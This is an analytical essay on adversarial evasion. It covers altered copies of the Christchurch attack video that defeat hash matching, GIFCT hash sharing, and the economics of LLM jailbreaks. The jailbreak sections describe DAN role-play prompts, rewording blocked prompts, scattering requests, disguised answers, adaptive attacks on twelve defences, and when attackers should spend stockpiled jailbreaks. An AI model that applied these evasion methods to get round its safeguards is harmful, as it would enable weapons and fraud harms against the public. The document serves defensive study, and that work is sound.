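Facebook detected some of these copies by matching their sound. An audio hash might record which frequencies are strongest at each moment, and these change much less than the picture when someone films a screen. One audio hash can therefore match many visual versions that keep the original soundtrack. Audio matching does not work on silent clips or still images.

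### Hundreds of versions, each made in seconds

Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Rosen attributed them to two groups in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. A core group worked together to upload versions edited to defeat detection. A much broader group unintentionally made copies harder to match by filming a television, recording a computer screen or cutting the footage for a website. Some people in this broader group wanted to promote the killer, others were curious, and others wanted to condemn him.

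Finding an exploit took weeks in some of the earlier cases, but it took almost no work here. If each version took 30 seconds to make, all 800 took less than seven hours. If Facebook's staff needed ten minutes to find, check and hash each one, their response took 133 hours. People didn't need to share methods or pay someone to find an exploit, because they could make new versions themselves with ordinary phones and computers.

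Under these conditions, a defender gains more from updates that each block many versions than from faster updates. Suppose the 800 versions appeared evenly over 24 hours, and each got past the filter until staff hashed it an hour later. About 33 versions would be getting through at any moment. Cutting the delay to half an hour would leave about 17. With the delay still at an hour, a matching method that recognised nine out of ten new versions in advance would leave about three, and staff would have only 80 versions to hash. Staff would have to hash every new version within six minutes to get the same result through speed alone.

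The number that got through may have been smaller, since Facebook didn't say how many of the 800 versions its existing hashes already covered. Speed also mattered a great deal at the start, because stopping the broadcast before anyone recorded it would have left nothing to copy. Once a copy was on a file-sharing site, removing the original faster would not have removed that copy.

A classifier that could recognise previously unseen footage of a shooting would have an even wider scope. Facebook had classifiers for violent content, but this video didn't trigger them. According to Rosen, such classifiers need thousands of training examples, and attacks filmed in this way are rare. Live broadcasts of video games can also look like real attacks. If the system flagged thousands of those, reviewers might miss a real one. Mohan said that Islamic State videos often carry logos, which help YouTube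 find new copies. An individual attacker's broadcast has no such mark, and until the attack begins there is nothing to match it against.

Facebook also simplified its reviewers' decisions by banning the footage entirely, even in a news report or a post that condemned the attack. Reviewers then didn't have to judge why someone had posted it, but people with a good reason to show it weren't allowed to.

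### Sharing hashes between platforms

An altered copy that Facebook has hashed can still appear on YouTube or on a much smaller site. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit organisation that began in 2017 with four member companies, runs a database of hashes that members can use to detect copies other members have already identified. After Christchurch, Facebook used it to share hashes of its 800 or so versions of the video.

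GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the hash database works. A company that finds terrorist content computes its hash, labels it and adds it to the database if it meets the inclusion rules. Other companies compare their users' uploads with the database. A company that finds a match decides what to do under its own policies. The companies share no user data, and adding a hash doesn't automatically remove anything from another platform.

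If hashing 800 versions takes 133 hours, 23 services working separately would need more than 3,000 hours, but by sharing hashes they can do the work once. Each service still has to keep comparing uploads and reviewing matches. Members choose how much to take part, so a company can use other members' hashes while contributing few of its own.

At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes, some exact and some perceptual. They represented roughly 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images and 79,000 videos). GIFCT (2025) gave the same number of items a year earlier, but members added about 123,500 hashes in between, so the item count may be out of date.

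GIFCT had 44 members when it held its annual forum in November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026), but not all of them use the database. The report for 2025 names 23 services that were using it or connecting to it. TikTok, which joined GIFCT that year, is not among them. X, a founding member as Twitter, left in 2025.

The inclusion rules originally covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list. As a result, nearly all the hashes concerned al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State and similar organisations, and the manifestos of far-right attackers fell outside the rules, as GIFCT (2021) acknowledged. In 2019 GIFCT added attackers' footage of their own violence, and it later added manifestos and links to pages that host forbidden content.

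### Objections to the shared database

A hash identifies footage but not the reason for posting it. The same recording of a killing can be propaganda on one account, news on another and evidence of a war crime on a third. A stricter matching threshold doesn't solve this, because the match is correct. News organisations can appeal and usually have their own copy. A witness in a war zone may have lost the phone that held the original, and if the platform blocks the upload, investigators may never learn that the footage existed.

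GIFCT replies that each member decides for itself what to do about a match, so members can consider context. This also partly answers another criticism, that one company's mistake can spread to every platform. If reviewers at a second company look at the content, they can notice that the first company labelled it wrongly.

But GIFCT lets members decide how to use the hashes, so a company can remove every match automatically. Facebook did this with copies of the Christchurch video, and YouTube stopped waiting for its reviewers before removing videos. Companies are most tempted to skip review during an attack, when members are also adding new hashes fastest.

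Critics also object that outsiders can't audit the database. Only GIFCT and members who have signed an agreement have access to it, and nobody can turn a hash back into the picture it came from. Members can record whether they agree with a label, and the vast majority of this feedback is favourable, but it covers only about 2% of the hashes, and members choose which ones to comment on. About three quarters of the hashes with a behaviour label are labelled "glorification of terrorist acts", which takes more judgement to identify than an exact copy of a known attack video.

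GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* responds to some of these concerns. START, an American research consortium on terrorism, worked with GIFCT on recommendations to make the database more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT planned to carry them out during 2025. The review covered the inclusion criteria, but members can still misapply good criteria. An independent check could be fairly small. If auditors examined 1,000 randomly chosen items and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.3%. But they would need to see the original content, some of which members delete when their retention periods end.

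### Buffalo and later attacks

After Christchurch, GIFCT's members agreed on a protocol for attacks that the perpetrator films. Under it, GIFCT alerts all its members, who begin sharing hashes of the footage. GIFCT used the protocol on 14 May 2022, when a gunman broadcast his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) reports that members added hashes of about 870 distinct items in just under 26 hours. About 740 of the items were still images, which audio matching can't recognise. GIFCT had planned to share hashes of manifestos and of links to copies on other sites, but neither system was ready.

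GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) gives a total close to Buffalo's for an attack in Kuching, Malaysia, in October 2026, the most recent case with published figures. It reports that members added only about 42 items after an attack in Rome a month earlier. GIFCT (2026) also gives a fairly low total for an attack on a mosque in San Diego that May.

| Attack | How long the protocol was active | Distinct items added |
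| --- | --- | --- |
| Buffalo, May 2022 | 26 hours | 870 |
| San Diego, May 2026 | 46 hours | 110 |
| Rome, September 2026 | 23 hours | 42 |
| Kuching, October 2026 | 31 hours | 826 |

These figures don't show whether platforms have become faster, because they leave out how long each copy stayed online and how many people saw it. A high count may mean that people made many versions, or that members were good at finding and sharing them, so it doesn't necessarily mean a poor response. Members added about 130 distinct videos after Buffalo, compared with more than 800 after Christchurch, but the Christchurch figure comes from Facebook and covers a longer period.

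Having a protocol is still an improvement on 2019, and GIFCT now uses it often. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists seven activations for attackers' own footage between January and early October 2026, up from two in all of 2025. Members have to start again each time because hashes of one attack don't match footage of the next.

GIFCT activated the protocol the morning after the San Diego attack. The delay may be weak evidence about the platforms, because the killers hadn't broadcast publicly. CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show* reports that they were on a private call on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. One person on the call used a second phone to show the video to someone on Discord, who recorded it. The recording later circulated on "gore websites", among other places.

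The work of removing footage continues after the protocol ends. Years later, the SPLC, an American civil rights organisation, found dozens of copies of three attack videos on Facebook, X and other platforms. Most early copies were close to the originals, but some later ones were songs that mixed the sounds of an attack with music.

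## Jailbreak prompts shared online

One jailbreak prompt can get a chatbot to answer many different forbidden questions, whereas the people who altered the Christchurch video were all trying to spread the same footage. The user copies the prompt, adds a question at the end and sends it, which takes about a minute each time.

People began posting jailbreak prompts soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse certain requests, and in many early prompts users tried to get around this by asking it to play a character with no rules. The best-known character was called DAN, short for "do anything now". A Reddit forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks gained 12,800 members in six months. On another site, JailbreakChat, users voted for the prompts that worked, so a newcomer could take one from the top of the list, which OpenAI's staff could also read.

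### Who wrote the prompts

The largest early survey is *Do Anything Now* by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023). They collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, prompt-sharing websites, two public datasets and invitation-based chat groups on Discord. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from users' own tags.

These jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which posted only one. Only 28 accounts (3.5%) kept posting for more than 100 days. They averaged nine prompts each and supplied roughly 18% of the total. The most active one, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models. As in Varian's best-shot case, a few people did the sustained work and many more could use the results. The true concentration may be higher or lower, since one person can run several accounts and some accounts repost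 other people's prompts.

Shen and colleagues also sorted the jailbreaks by wording and found 131 families of similar prompts, which they call "communities". About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. A typical small family came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest families lasted 208 days on average, and 24 accounts spread each across seven sources. The researchers suspect that people copy and modify the prompts that work, while the others soon disappear.

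Free riding did little to discourage people from searching for jailbreaks, because many of them enjoy it. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), which draws on interviews with people who attack language models, describes a "team effort" in which they borrow each other's prompts and take care to give credit. In a survey of chatbot users, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), about 13% said they had jailbroken a chatbot for entertainment, 14% to explore its limits and 13% to get specific information. Some gave more than one reason. For the first two groups, searching is more like a hobby, so they will produce exploits that would not be worth finding for profit.

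### How well the prompts worked, and for how long

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 largest families. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted, and asked every question five times. An attempt counted as a success only if the model answered the question. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, the average prompt succeeded 68.5% of the time and the best one 99.8%.

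These figures overstate what the jailbreaks added, because the model answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. It answered almost all the questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak, and slightly fewer with one. The jailbreaks had a clearer effect on questions about illegal activity, of which the model answered 5% without a jailbreak, 52% with an average jailbreak and all with the best.

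Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. That is how long people could find the prompt, which may differ from how long it worked. Tests on three dated versions of GPT-3.5 give a better idea of the exploit lifetime:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average prompt | Best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
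| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The prompts worked about as well in June as in March, so OpenAI left this type of exploit open for at least three and a half months. With the costs in the opening example, an exploit that lasts 100 days is worth finding for a group of just 21 attackers.

By November, OpenAI had stopped most of the prompts at once. The model still answered as many of the questions as before when they came without a jailbreak, so OpenAI had not made it stricter in general. But it refused even to add one and one if the sum followed a known jailbreak. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. The safeguard also stopped most prompts from the smaller families, but three of the lesser-known prompts, two of them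 from Discord, still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

Attackers could have repaired the blocked prompts with little effort. Light rewording raised the average success rate from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%, and the best prompt's from 47.7% to 85.7%. Finding a version that did better than the original usually took fewer than ten attempts, so even after an update that stopped hundreds of known prompts, attackers needed only minutes more to make the next one.

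A looser match would risk blocking innocent users, because most of the jailbreaks closely resembled ordinary prompts for role-playing games, in which the user also asks the model to play a character. Separate moderation tools helped little. The best of the three that Shen and colleagues tested lowered the average prompt's success rate by nine percentage points.

### Training a filter on a single example

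Since attackers reword a prompt as soon as it stops working, a defender can try to write the rewordings first. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six known attack strategies. Their best method had four steps:

1. The defender observes one successful jailbreak that uses each strategy.
2. A language model summarises the strategy and writes about 1,000 variations on the example, each aimed at a different forbidden request.
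3. The defender trains a guard model, a classifier that reads each request before the chatbot does, on these variations and an equal number of harmless requests.
4. The defender adjusts the guard's threshold so that the system refuses about as many requests as before.

In tests on three chatbots, using forbidden requests that were not in the training data, the guard cut the success rate of the original strategies by a factor of more than 240. It also cut the success rate of altered forms of each strategy that it had not seen, such as the same trick in a different code, by a factor of more than 15.

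Most of the improvement came from the variations. When the researchers trained the guard on only the six examples, repeated many times, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average across both sets. With 1,000 variations per strategy, about 1.3% did. A cheaper method, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also did well against the original strategies but much worse against the altered ones. It had roughly the same weakness as OpenAI's November 2023 safeguard.

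Suppose half of an attacker's altered prompts worked before the update and about one in 30 work after it. The attacker would then need around 30 attempts to find a new exploit instead of two. This is harder, but still manageable for someone with a program that sends the attempts. The defender, however, needs to catch only one successful prompt to repeat the update, which requires no new idea from an engineer.

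The guard refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Peng and colleagues point out that this result may be too optimistic, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. The guard could have partly adapted to that collection. A company whose customers write about chemistry or computer security might see more false positives.

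The experiment also starts when the defender already has an example of a jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that someone can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it, for instance through slow human review. Most of the exploit lifetime may pass before that happens. If a company takes ten days to notice a jailbreak and one day to retrain its guard, halving the training time saves half a day, while halving the time to notice saves five days. Peng and colleagues suggest that companies monitor their traffic and pay outsiders to report jailbreaks.

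Even a fast response comes too late if one answer is enough to cause great harm. It works better against misuse that needs many exchanges over days or weeks, such as running a fraud, because the defender can cut the attacker off partway. Peng and colleagues also chose the altered attacks in advance. A real attacker could study the new guard and look for its weaknesses, and the researchers leave open how well it would then work.

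### Retraining as the prompts change

A guard becomes outdated even if nobody attacks it deliberately, because the prompts that people share change over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly this happens, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated traffic. Piet and colleagues took 76 prompts from JailbreakChat and drew ten a day, assuming that half of users pick the prompts with the most votes and half pick those gaining votes fastest. The other 900 came from Shen and colleagues' collection. Piet and colleagues checked those by hand and rejected about two thirds, often because a prompt suited only one kind of story and couldn't be used for other requests. The 1,405 jailbreaks therefore probably include many that were of little use to anyone but their author.

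A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then had the detector label each week's requests itself and retrained it as if those labels were correct. Over the whole period, with the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless requests, the results were:

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught |
| --- | --- |
| Trained once, on the first month | 95.8% |
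| Retrained weekly on labels from people | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% |

After the first month, the defender could keep the detector current without paying anyone to label data. This worked because the shared prompts changed slowly. In any one week, most new jailbreaks were similar enough to old ones for the detector to label them correctly, and it then learned from what was new in them. The method worked less well when the detector began with only one week of labelled data. That detector couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining.

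The limit on false positives matters because harmless requests far outnumber jailbreaks. If a service received a million harmless requests and 1,000 jailbreaks a day, the retrained detector with a limit of 0.1% would stop 997 jailbreaks and block 1,000 harmless requests, so about half of its refusals would be mistakes. Raising the limit to 1% would stop one more jailbreak a day and block 9,000 more harmless requests.

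Piet and colleagues kept all the old data when they retrained. This should prevent the cycle that Dalvi and colleagues found in spam, where old tricks worked again once the filter no longer screened for them. But the training set grows every week, so each update costs more than the last.

A detector can't learn from attacks that it labels as harmless. When the researchers tried two types of machine-generated jailbreak missing from the data, the detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful ones. They built a second system for such cases. It looks for conversations in which the chatbot gave a harmful answer, separates the suspected jailbreak from the user's question, and tries the jailbreak on ten other forbidden questions. If the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak, one that works for most forbidden requests. This caught 51% and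 79% of the successful new attacks. The system is too slow to run on every request and blocked 1% of harmless ones in the tests, so it is better suited to alerting staff than to stopping users.

With both systems in place, how long an exploit lasts depends mainly on how original it is. A reworded version of a known prompt may never work, while a new kind of attack can last until a person or the second system detects it, however often the company retrains. This assumes that attackers ignore the detector. Someone who knew that it trained on its own labels could try to shift them gradually, much as spammers tried to poison Bayesian filters.

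### Reasons to keep a jailbreak secret

Publishing a jailbreak also gives the defender an example, and Peng and colleagues needed only one. Shen and colleagues describe a family of prompts that began on Discord and took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In the comments, users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, so that nobody would detect them.

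Hobbyists who find a jailbreak prompt and want credit for it have to publish it. Someone who wants to use the model's answers gains nothing from strangers using the same prompt, and any of those strangers may expose it. Public collections therefore contain mostly prompts from people with little reason to hide them, and a detector trained on these collections may do worse against the people a company fears most.

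Skilled attackers probably do have jailbreaks worth keeping secret. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes tests by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it got detailed answers to at least 75% of the questions in one area of harm. Attacks guided by experts produced more universal jailbreaks than automated search alone, and these carried over better to other areas. FAR.AI kept the areas separate because people who write ransomware rarely also build bombs. A ransomware group loses little if its jailbreak is useless for bomb-making, and it has no reason to tell people who build bombs about it.

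### How long to wait

An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret must still decide when to use it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 post on the Deep Learning Science Substack, offers a simple model of this choice. If the attacker waits, the defender may close the gap. But AI models are becoming more capable, so a jailbreak that still works in a year will give access to a more useful model.

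Let the chance that the jailbreak still works halve every h months. Let its value be one unit today, and let it grow by another unit every τ months. An attacker who waits Δ months can then expect

U(Δ) = (1 + Δ/τ) · 2^(−Δ/h).

Another month of waiting raises the value by a fraction 1/(τ + Δ) and lowers the chance of success by a fraction of about ln 2/h. At first the gain may be larger than the loss, but it shrinks as the value accumulates. The best time to use the jailbreak is when the two are equal, which gives

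Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ,

or zero if this is negative. For τ, the post uses 4.3 months, roughly the time in which the length of task that AI models can complete has been doubling, according to the evaluation organisation METR. The results for three half-lives are:

| Half-life h | Best delay | Chance it still works | Value if it works | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | none | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
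| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 4.0 | 1.9 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life is longer than τ ln 2, or about three months. If attackers behave this way, companies see only the jailbreaks that people are willing to reveal today, and the companies' safeguards are weaker than they look.

The prompts that Shen and colleagues tested give a rough idea of h. Their average success rate fell from 68.5% to 10.3% in the eight months between the March and November versions, equivalent to halving every three months. Waiting stops being worthwhile at almost exactly that rate. But those prompts were public, and the drop seems to have come from a single update. A secret jailbreak should last longer. The post mentions an estimate that secret flaws in ordinary software last about five years. With a half-life that long, the formula gives a delay of almost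 seven years, which is hard to believe in a field that changes this fast.

If a jailbreak has a half-life of six months, waiting to use it gains the attacker only 22% on average, with a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. A criminal who needs money this month would probably use the jailbreak at once. If he discounts future income by 5% a month, the best delay falls from 4.4 months to 1.7.

The model also assumes that the attacker takes all the value at once, whereas most criminals would use a jailbreak repeatedly until it stopped working. If using it made discovery no more likely, they would have no reason to wait, since they could start now and still have it later. But if the half-life falls to h′ once the attacker starts using the jailbreak, and he earns something from it every month, the best delay becomes (h − h′)/ln 2 − τ. With a half-life of six months in storage and one month in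 use, the best delay is 2.9 months. If use shortens the half-life only to four months, it is best for him to start immediately. Close monitoring by the defender therefore shortens the life of every jailbreak in use, but it also gives attackers more reason to save their best ones.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that value grows linearly. If the value doubled every 4.3 months, an attacker facing a six-month half-life would always do better by waiting longer, so he would never use the jailbreak. With a half-life below 4.3 months, he would use it at once. The post acknowledges that growth could be faster or slower than linear. METR's figure also measures the length of tasks, and nobody has shown that criminal profits follow task length.

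The starting value matters as much as the growth. At a six-month half-life, the attacker's best delay drops to almost nothing if today's models are already worth two units to him, and rises to 8.7 months if they are worth nothing to him yet. A fraudster who needs fluent letters has had little reason to wait since 2023, but a group that wants an AI model to break into well-defended networks by itself may have had good reason to wait.

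Most people who jailbreak chatbots clearly don't plan ahead, judging by the hobbyists on Reddit and the motives in the survey, so the post's other main assumption doesn't hold for them. But the post argues only that some well-funded groups are probably stockpiling jailbreaks, as others have stockpiled software flaws. It offers no direct evidence, though a successful stockpile would stay secret. The requests for secrecy on Discord show that some users thought about detection, but not that anyone was saving a jailbreak for a better model. A few strategic groups could still matter more than thousands of hobbyists if they intend to do far more harm.

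A defender who suspects that such groups exist needs updates with a wide scope, which can close a secret jailbreak by accident while stopping something else. Responding faster to known attacks is not enough, because the defender has not seen the stored ones. The altered strategies in the experiment by Peng and colleagues were a small test of such updates, since the guard stopped most of them without prior exposure to any of them. If such updates cut the half-life of a stored jailbreak from six months to two, an attacker who follows the model will use it immediately, and the defender will have a chance to see it.

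## Paid crowds testing AI classifiers

A company can pay people to find and report jailbreaks before attackers use them. In red teaming, people look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with the owner's permission. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report.

In the opening example, 1,000 attackers who share an exploit do $240,000 of harm if the defender takes 30 days to stop it. Suppose the defender can buy the exploit for $20,000 before the attackers find it. The update costs the same either way, so the defender spends an extra $20,000 to prevent $240,000 of harm. But the attackers might never have found the exploit, so the purchase is worthwhile only if the chance that they would have is above about 8%.

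### Rules turned into training examples

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a bounty to test a pair of safety classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers built them to stop universal jailbreaks that could help someone without expertise make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Such a person needs many detailed answers and can't check whether they are right, so the researchers worried less about an occasional lapse by the model than about a method that works on almost every question.

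They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should permit and forbid. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines, and forbids helping anyone obtain or purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for each category. Other programs translated and reworded these examples or added known jailbreak techniques, and a model generated further attacks.

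The researchers trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway, so an attacker has to get past both.

The constitution is about as broad as a legal standard, but Anthropic works out in advance how it applies to many examples, whereas courts do this one case at a time. To cover a new danger, staff can add a category and generate new examples, but they then have to retrain and test the classifiers. Without the list of permitted content, the classifiers would refuse far more harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones.

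### The first bounty

Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and an estimated 183 actively participated. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions their method worked on. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Testers knew how the system worked, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once after learning which answers had counted.

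Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody found a universal jailbreak. In nine of the 113 reports, testers got answers to more than six of the ten questions, but in none did they get answers to all ten. When an answer had to match the full detail of an unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions. One report seemed to succeed on all ten, but it relied on a fault in the installation that let the answer keep running for up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged it.

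Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per hour of testing. Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than weaknesses in the classifiers. To save staff from reading every answer closely, a language model graded each one by looking for points that a harmful answer would contain. Some testers asked innocent-sounding versions of the questions, and others got the model to write long answers that mentioned more of the expected points. The grading scheme was itself a rule system, and testers who earned money from it soon found ways to score well without showing Anthropic what it wanted to know.

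Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success would be of little use to someone attempting a process with many steps. An attacker with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, the best tester's rate, would have a 0.6% chance of getting ten in a row. The researchers offer their own version of this calculation, which also allows for partial answers, only as an illustration. It treats the steps as independent, and an attacker who can keep rewording a failed question will do better than the calculated odds.

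A more serious limitation is that the tested system was far too strict to release, refusing about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version with a longer list of permitted content and classifiers based on a smaller model. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

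The bounty's testers never attacked the improved version, so the thousands of hours of testing and the 0.38 points come from different systems. Quoting them together makes the improved version sound better tested than it was. The 0.38 points also apply only to classifiers for chemical weapons. With the bounty's wider constitution, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

### The public demonstration

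In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of the classifiers online and let anyone attack it. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one at each level. Over about five days, they sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people passed all eight levels, and one of them did it with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000.

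The successful participants used familiar methods, such as codes, role-play and harmless substitutes for forbidden words. Sharma and colleagues had trained the classifiers on several of these methods, so the participants seem to have won more through persistence and new combinations than through a new idea.

The public crowd put in somewhat less effort than the bounty's testers but got much further, most likely because a system open to the public can't refuse 44% of harmless requests. Each request that a classifier lets through gives an attacker more room to work, as Lowd and Meek had found with spam filters. An open crowd can also accumulate effort quickly. A single full-time tester would have needed almost two years to put in the demonstration's 3,700 hours.

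### A cheaper system with fewer known gaps

Anthropic published a successor in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the old design in further tests. In one, the attacker scatters a forbidden request through harmless material and has the model reassemble it. In the other, the model answers in disguised terms, which a classifier that sees only the answer may not recognise.

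Both kinds tend to make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of the questions right on a difficult science test, but it got 49% and 32% when the researchers put the questions through two attacks of this type. Attackers lose quality every time they use such an attack, and sharing the method doesn't prevent this. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find another with a smaller loss.

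Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. It cost about 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they built a two-stage version in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. The small classifier costs a third as much per exchange, so the two together cost about 43% (33% plus 10%) as much as running the larger one on everything. Newer models and better engineering reduced the cost further. A false alarm by the small classifier uses only a little extra computing, since the larger one can still clear the request.

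The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the chatbot already produces as it writes. In one example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe sends roughly 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines both scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so an attacker who fools one may not fool the other.

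Anthropic ran a bounty on each version, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000 and eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Test queries | Serious weaknesses | Queries per find | Running cost (old system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
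| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic measured the final system's refusal rate by running it in the background on real traffic for a month, up to 1 January 2026. The paper's 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier. Compared with the old pair, the final system is about 29 times cheaper. If the old pair still added about 24% to the cost of running the chatbot, the final system adds less than 1%.

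Testers found too few weaknesses to rank the systems with confidence. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old pair, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, in which testers found eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, or one in 124,000. If these systems were no better than the old pair, chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. This calculation may overstate the evidence, because it treats every query as a separate try when one skilled tester may have found several of the weaknesses.

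Conditions also changed between rounds. The systems guarded different Claude models. Before testing the two-stage version, Anthropic replaced half the questions, raised the top prize and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. Most of these changes should have helped the testers, so the later systems may be somewhat stronger than the table suggests.

Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the old pair of classifiers, which took them 27 hours on average by their own account. They found one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. These are too few cases to show much about the typical time, and the figures leave out everyone who tried and failed. The tester who found the one serious weakness in the final system spent 30 hours, but the whole crowd spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system. If a group of attackers can't tell in advance which of them will succeed,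 the total time they need to find a weakness is closer to the larger figure.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. The bounty on the two-stage version had also ended reassuringly, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A crowd's failure to find a gap is therefore weak evidence that better-equipped people would fail too. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether the same experts attacked the final system.

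### Twelve defences that failed

Many published defences have had much weaker tests. Their designers often try only a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences with methods adapted to each one. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

Some of the defences are against jailbreaks, and the others are against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI model will read while working for somebody else. Where the researchers tested a defence with several chatbots, the table gives the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

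| Defence | How it works | Adapted attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt designed to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
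| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 94% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text distracts a model from a secret test task | Every case tried |
| MELON | Runs the job twice and compares the model's actions | 89% |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because the researchers kept each defence's original type of test. But against the seven defences they tried with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a standard fixed attack succeeded at most 28% of the time. It never succeeded against PIGuard or MELON, so anyone relying on that attack alone would have thought both were perfect.

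MELON depends partly on the attacker not knowing what the second run looks like. This secrecy helped, but not much. With another chatbot, Llama 3.3, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% of the time with it. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

The researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people entered, and together they beat all 40 challenges. Most attempts failed. In the MELON challenge, for example, no more than 2.4% of submissions worked against any of the chatbots. But a crowd makes so many attempts that a low success rate is enough. A search program attempted 29 of the same scenarios and solved 69% of them, while the crowd solved all 29. Among the people who attempted all 29, the best solved 75%, so the crowd's size accounted for much of its advantage.

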